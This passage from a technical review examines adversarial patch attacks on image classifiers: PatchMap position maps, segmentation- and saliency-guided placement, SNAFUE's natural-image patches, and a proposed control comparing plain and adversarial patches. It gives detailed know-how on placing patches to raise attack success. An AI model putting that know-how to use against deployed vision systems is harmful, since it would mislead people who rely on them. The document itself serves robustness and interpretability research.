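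The researchers also report that, in the preliminary test, testing every second pixel gave the same results as testing every pixel. They attribute this to the ResNet-50's first layer, which moves in steps of two pixels. A network with a different first layer would need to be checked separately.

### Where PatchMap needs labels

Because PatchMap keeps only images that the classifier gets right without the patch, the clean prediction can replace the true label in its success measure:

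$$f(x) = y \quad \Rightarrow \quad \mathbf{1}[f(x') \neq y] = \mathbf{1}[f(x') \neq f(x)]$$

$\mathbf{1}[\ldots]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The August 2025 preprint of *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* gives two definitions of success, one using the true label and the other using the classifier's prediction on the clean image.

Labels are still needed to select the images. Without them, an owner has to keep every image, so the map includes flips of predictions that were already wrong. These flips could change which of two positions looks more vulnerable if the gap between their flip rates is small enough. If the classifier is 80% accurate and the gap is more than 20 percentage points, the position with the higher flip rate must also have the higher labelled success rate, because the wrong 20% of predictions cannot account for the whole gap. With a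 smaller gap, the labelled success rates might rank the two positions the other way round.

### What the maps contain

The table shows success rates on ResNet-50 in per cent. In the last column, an image counts as a success if the patch worked at any position.

| Patch and width | Random position | Position chosen by segmentation | Best position on each image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plate, 50 pixels | 39 | 46 | 84 |
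| Plate, 25 pixels | 19 | 21 | 79 |
| Guitar, 50 pixels | 32 | 36 | 94 |
| Guitar, 25 pixels | 19 | 22 | 82 |

Whether a patch fools the classifier depends on its position. The smaller "plate" patch succeeds at about one position in five on average, but about four images in five have at least one position where it works. Even at 10 pixels wide, "plate" worked in at least one position on 69% of images and "guitar" on 71%. A patch that size covers 0.2% of the image (the text mistakenly gives 2%).

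PatchMap contains no plain-square runs at the same positions, so it cannot show how much of the 69% depends on the adversarial pattern.

The two patches are also vulnerable to different readings depending on the summary. "Guitar" has a successful position on more images, but "plate" succeeds at more positions overall. The researchers describe this with a curve:

$$\text{ASR}_q = \Pr[\text{the patch succeeds at more than a share } q \text{ of positions}]$$

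At $q = 0$ the curve gives the success rate at the best position, and the area under the curve equals the average success rate at a random position. An attacker who can choose the position would prefer "guitar", but one who cannot control where the camera points would do better with "plate".

The confidence results for the 50-pixel "plate" patch on ResNet-50 contradict each other. The true class's probability falls by an average of 0.62 at the worst position on each image, but a separate comparison gives falls of 0.63 at random positions and 0.69 at positions chosen by segmentation. No position can produce a larger fall than the worst one on the same image, so these figures must come from different images or definitions, or some of them are wrong. The figures for the 25-pixel patch do not have this problem, with falls of 0.38 at random positions, 0.42 at chosen ones and 0.60 at the worst.

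Most hot-spots, the positions where a patch has the strongest effect, are on the object, particularly on distinctive parts such as a dog's head, though much of the object is not a hot-spot. In the published peer reviews of *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, the researchers add that larger patches produce broader vulnerable areas and that training a network to resist attacks shifts the hot-spots without removing them. They illustrate the link between hot-spots and object parts with example pictures but do not count how often it holds.

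### Finding hot-spots with a segmentation model

If hot-spots usually lie on the object, a model that outlines objects should predict them without running the attacked classifier. The researchers used DeepLab-v3+, a segmentation network that estimates the probability that each pixel belongs to one of several kinds of object or to the background. For each patch position, they added up the probabilities that the covered pixels were not background, then chose the position with the highest total.

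The abstract claims that this raises success rates by 8 to 13 percentage points over random or fixed placement. The results support the 13-point gain for the 50-pixel "plate" patch on four standard ImageNet networks, compared with the best of four preset positions around the centre. They don't support the 8-point gain over random placement, which averages 6.5 points in the preprint and 6.0 in the journal version for the same patch and networks. Across the 31 combinations of network, patch and size in the journal version, the gain over random placement never exceeds 7 points, and the averages for each patch and size range from 2.4 to 5.0 points. Fixed placement is also a weak baseline, since it did worse than random placement in 30 of the 31 combinations.

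Placing the patch on the object therefore helps a little, but it leaves most of the effect of position unexplained. For the 50-pixel "plate" patch on ResNet-50, the best position beats a random one by 45 points, and using segmentation to choose the position gains 7 of those points. No rule could gain all of the remaining 38, because the best position is known only after trying them all.

The fall in the classifier's confidence correlated strongly with segmentation confidence only where segmentation confidence was above 0.2. The researchers suggest that a patch on the background works by adding a new object to the scene, so it matters little which part of the background it covers. This is plausible, and placing a plain square at the same positions would test it.

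A peer reviewer asked for a comparison with patch placement guided by Grad-CAM or other saliency maps. The researchers declined, saying that Grad-CAM needs access to the network's internals while their method does not. Other studies have made that comparison.

### High-saliency positions and the positions used in training

Fendley, Lennon and colleagues (2020), in *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None*, tested whether patches work best where the classifier's saliency map is highest. They computed gradient saliency for each picture's class and put patches at the point of highest saliency, the point of lowest saliency or a random point. They combined each of these three placement rules in training with each of the three in testing, which gives nine combinations. They used a ResNet-50 and made patches for 100 target classes.

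Success depended heavily on the target class, so they report separate averages for the 15 most effective targets, the middle 15 and the 15 least effective. The table gives success rates for the middle and least effective groups, in per cent:

| Target classes | Position in training | Tested at high saliency | Tested at random | Tested at low saliency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 15 | High saliency | 88.8 | 82.1 | 73.3 |
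| Middle 15 | Random | 89.7 | 84.2 | 76.7 |
| Middle 15 | Low saliency | 72.9 | 65.3 | 88.5 |
| Least effective 15 | High saliency | 47.5 | 34.3 | 23.8 |
| Least effective 15 | Random | 42.7 | 34.9 | 23.8 |
| Least effective 15 | Low saliency | 25.6 | 18.8 | 49.7 |

Fendley and colleagues describe the gain from high-saliency positions as slight and not statistically significant. This fits the results for the most effective targets, where patches trained at random positions succeeded on 96.0% of pictures when placed at high-saliency positions and 94.8% when placed at random, which left hardly any room for improvement. It does not fit the middle group well, because patches trained at random positions did 13 points better there at high saliency than at low saliency, while the standard deviation between target classes was only about 3 to 5 points.

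They also conclude that a patch works best when training and testing use the same placement rule. The figures support this strongly only for patches trained at low-saliency positions. In the middle group, these patches did 15.6 points better at low-saliency positions than at high-saliency ones, whereas patches trained at random positions did 13.1 points worse. Training at low-saliency positions therefore shifted this difference by almost 29 points, while training at high-saliency positions shifted it by only about 2 points in the other direction.

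This reversal is a serious problem for treating a vulnerability map as a map of the regions the classifier uses. The map would be brightest where the classifier's saliency was high if the patch was trained at random positions, but where saliency was low if the patch was trained at low-saliency positions. Only the patch changed, so the regions that the classifier normally uses must have been the same in both cases.

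It is unclear why the low-saliency patches did worse on the object. Moving a patch onto the object hides evidence for the original class, which should help the patch fool the classifier. Perhaps the pattern had adapted to plain surroundings, or to positions near the edge of the frame, where low-saliency points may be more common.

The newer comparison by Kazoom and colleagues seems to show a much larger advantage for placing patches by saliency. Besides ImageNet, they tested images of German traffic signs, where the sign is usually near the middle. With 32-pixel patches and a ViT-B/16 network, the success rate was 89.5% at the Grad-CAM peak, 41.5% at the centre and 1.3% at random positions.

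Part of this gap may come from the training procedure, which places the patch at the Grad-CAM peak. The test at that peak therefore matches the training position, while the tests at the centre and at random positions may not. The Grad-CAM maps are also computed for the target class rather than the class that the classifier gives the clean picture. A peak in such a map marks the place that already looks most like the target, which may not contain the evidence that the patch has to outweigh.

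Other results from the same work suggest the opposite. On ViT-B/32, 32-pixel patches succeeded on 98.0% of ImageNet images when placed at the centre, but on only 33.4% when placed at the Grad-CAM peak. When Kazoom and colleagues trained patches only to produce the target class, without also requiring them to look natural, the success rates were 75.6% at the centre, 74.4% at random positions and 73.8% at the peak.

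With the full training objective, the same experiment gives 99.89% at the centre and 97.91% at random positions. The paper's main results, for what appears to be the same network and patch size, give 79.89% and 87.91%. The differences are exactly 20 and 10 points, which suggests typing errors in one of the tables. The Grad-CAM peak's advantage over a random position is 2 points with the first set of figures and 12 with the main results.

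### Pasting in natural images

We can't be sure what a classifier is responding to in an optimised patch. A patch that looks a little like a toaster may work because of the visible toaster or because of a fine pattern that people wouldn't notice. The response to a photograph of a cat is easier to interpret, because nobody adjusted its pixels to change the classifier's output.

Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, developed an automatic search for natural images that act as patches. They call it SNAFUE, short for Search for Natural Adversarial Features Using Embeddings. For a source class such as "envelope" and a target class such as "carton", it works as follows:

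1. An image generator produces synthetic patches that push pictures of envelopes towards "carton", and the search keeps the ten most effective.
2. The attacked network, a ResNet-18, processes these patches and 265,457 natural images. Its last internal layer before the logits gives a list of numbers for each, the embedding.
3. The search selects the 300 natural images whose embeddings are most similar to those of the synthetic patches. It leaves out any image for which the network already ranks "carton" among its top ten classes.
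4. It pastes each of the 300 at random positions into 50 pictures of envelopes and keeps the ten that raise the probability of "carton" most.

The natural patches that tended to make the network classify an envelope as a "carton" were mostly pictures of cats. Casper and colleagues attribute this to a bias in the training data. Presumably many photographs of cartons had cats sitting in them. Similarly, pictures of young children made the network classify a tandem bicycle as a "tricycle". In other cases, the network seemed to treat different things as alike. Pictures of black and white birds made it classify images as killer whales, and pictures of red or orange cars made it classify them as fiddler crabs.

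Such combinations may never occur in an ordinary test set. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), which also presents SNAFUE, notes that this limits methods that only examine a classifier's mistakes on a fixed collection of images. These methods will miss the error if the collection has no envelope with a cat on it.

For their main quantitative test, Casper and colleagues paired each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes with the five classes that the network most often confused it with. They kept ten natural patches for each of the 5,000 pairs. They defined a patch's success rate as the share of patched pictures that the network assigned to the target class minus the share of unpatched pictures that it assigned to that class. Of the 50,000 patches, 3,451 (6.9%) had a success rate of at least 50%.

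As a control, they cut patches from the centre of pictures that showed the target class and screened them in the same way, and 10.4% reached 50%. Natural patches from other classes, such as a cat on an envelope for the target "carton", still reached 50% about two-thirds as often. Another useful control would have been the best ten of 300 randomly chosen natural images, which would show how much the similarity search contributes beyond the screening.

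The success rates are probably somewhat too high for new pictures, because the same 50 source pictures were used to choose and score the ten patches. In all but one of the 5,000 pairs, at least one patch fooled the network on at least one picture. This result is weaker than it sounds, because each pair had ten selected patches and 50 pictures, and the network already tended to confuse the two classes.

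Attacks between unrelated classes were much harder. When the researchers tried to make the classifier mistake ten kinds of clothing for ten kinds of traffic object, only one of 1,000 natural patches succeeded on at least half the pictures, although the optimised patches usually did. Optimised patches must therefore contain something that natural pictures with similar embeddings mostly lack, so the objects they resemble can't fully explain their success.

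Natural images do not always make the interpretation clear either. The patches that made the classifier label a hippopotamus an "Indian elephant" simply showed African elephants, which the filter had missed. For a pair of dog breeds, the patches shared brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass, and Casper and colleagues could not tell which of these mattered.

One encouraging test comes from a companion study, which compared nine tools by how well they helped people identify trojans. These are features that researchers had deliberately taught a network to respond to, so the correct answers were known. SNAFUE and the kind of synthetic patch it starts from did best overall.

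### Features and positions

PatchMap keeps the content of the patch fixed and varies its position, while SNAFUE varies the content and averages over random positions. SNAFUE's envelope result therefore shows that adding a cat makes "carton" more likely, wherever the cat is, but doesn't identify any part of the frame as important. A hot-spot in PatchMap does identify a position, but the cause could be the object there or the place in the frame.

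Mirroring the picture can separate these two causes when the object is off-centre. Suppose a banana lies on the left of a table and the vulnerability map is brightest on the left. The evaluator mirrors the picture and remakes the map without mirroring the patch. If the bright area moves to the right, it follows the banana. If it stays on the left, the classifier responds more strongly to the patch on that side of the frame, whatever the patch covers. An average over many pictures with the object in the centre cannot distinguish the two causes.

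The envelope result also shows that a cat can supply evidence for "carton", but not whether the network normally uses cats to recognise cartons. To test this, an evaluator would need clean pictures that contain a cat and that the network labels "carton", and would cover the cat with something plain. If "carton" still scores highest by almost the same margin, the network didn't need the cat to recognise cartons, even though a cat was enough to mislead it on envelopes.

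### From "a patch works here" to "the classifier uses this region"

A classifier relies on a region for a prediction if replacing the region's contents with something uninformative makes that prediction less likely. An adversarial patch does not test this, because the patch's own contents influence the prediction. A classifier can therefore be vulnerable to a patch in a region it does not rely on, or rely on a region where the patch fails to fool it.

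A patch can fool a classifier from a part of the image that the classifier doesn't normally use. For example, Karmon and colleagues' universal patches usually produced the target class when placed near a corner of the picture. This shows that strong enough evidence in a corner can outweigh the object, but it is not good evidence that the network normally recognises objects by the corners of photographs.

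A patch can also work poorly on a region that the classifier does use, as with the patches that Fendley and colleagues trained at low-saliency positions. A test with a single patch can miss a region that matters if another region is enough on its own, as with the sticker and the chrome kettle.

The opposite mistake is to attribute an effect to the patch's pattern when it comes from covering part of the image. *How To Simulate Patch Attacks*, the HEART library's guide to testing object detectors, warns about this possibility. A saliency map made after the attack does not show which of the two caused the effect, since the patches in *IAP* usually controlled the prediction even though the map's highest point was outside the patch.

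### Comparing object and background, plain and adversarial

An evaluator can separate the two effects by putting a plain patch and an adversarial patch of the same size on the object and on the background of each picture. This takes five classifier runs per picture, including the clean one, and no true labels. The evaluator can use a segmentation model to choose the object position, as in PatchMap, as long as the rule for choosing it is fixed before they see any predictions. Where the picture allows, the background position should be about as far from the centre of the frame as the object position.

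The following flip rates, in per cent, are invented to show how different outcomes would be read:

| Plain, object | Plain, background | Adversarial, object | Adversarial, background | What this supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 5 | 50 | 10 | The classifier relies on the object region, and the pattern adds little |
| 5 | 45 | 10 | 50 | The classifier relies on the surroundings, and the pattern adds little |
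| 5 | 5 | 80 | 80 | The pattern changes predictions wherever it is, so its success does not identify a region |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 80 | The pattern works better on backgrounds, possibly because of where it was trained |
| 5 | 5 | 80 | 20 | The pattern works better on the object, for reasons that flip rates cannot settle |

Only the two plain columns give direct evidence of what the classifier normally uses. In the row with flip rates of 5, 5, 80 and 80, those columns do not prove that the classifier ignores the object, because a small square may leave most of the banana visible. The evaluator should therefore repeat the plain test with larger squares and other fills.

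The last row most resembles a hot-spot on a vulnerability map, and it is the easiest to misread as evidence that the adversarial pattern has a special effect on the object, because the plain square flips few predictions there. The banana example at the start produces the same kind of result without any special effect. The pattern lowers the lead by 2 logits everywhere, and covering the banana lowers it by another 2, so a lead of 3 survives either one alone but not both together.

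Margins show this where flips do not. Write $P$ for the average fall in the margin with the plain patch and $A$ for the fall with the adversarial one, with subscripts for object and background. The pattern's extra effect on the object is:

$$I = (A_{\text{obj}} - P_{\text{obj}}) - (A_{\text{back}} - P_{\text{back}})$$

In the banana example this is (4 − 2) − (2 − 0) = 0, so the pattern has the same effect in both places and the hot-spot comes from covering the banana. With flips it is (1 − 0) − (0 − 0) = 1, the largest value possible for a pattern that flips nothing on the background. If $I$ is clearly above zero in margins as well as in flips, the pattern itself is more effective on the object, and the mirrored pictures can help show whether this is due to the object or its place in the frame.

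The published experiments cover only parts of this comparison. PatchMap and Fendley and colleagues tested adversarial patches at many positions but did not test plain ones. The TrojAI report compared both kinds on the background, and its results are good evidence that patches can succeed by adding content alone. Both kinds could share the same control, so adding a plain square to PatchMap would take one more run for each position and size on each image, or about 75 million in all.
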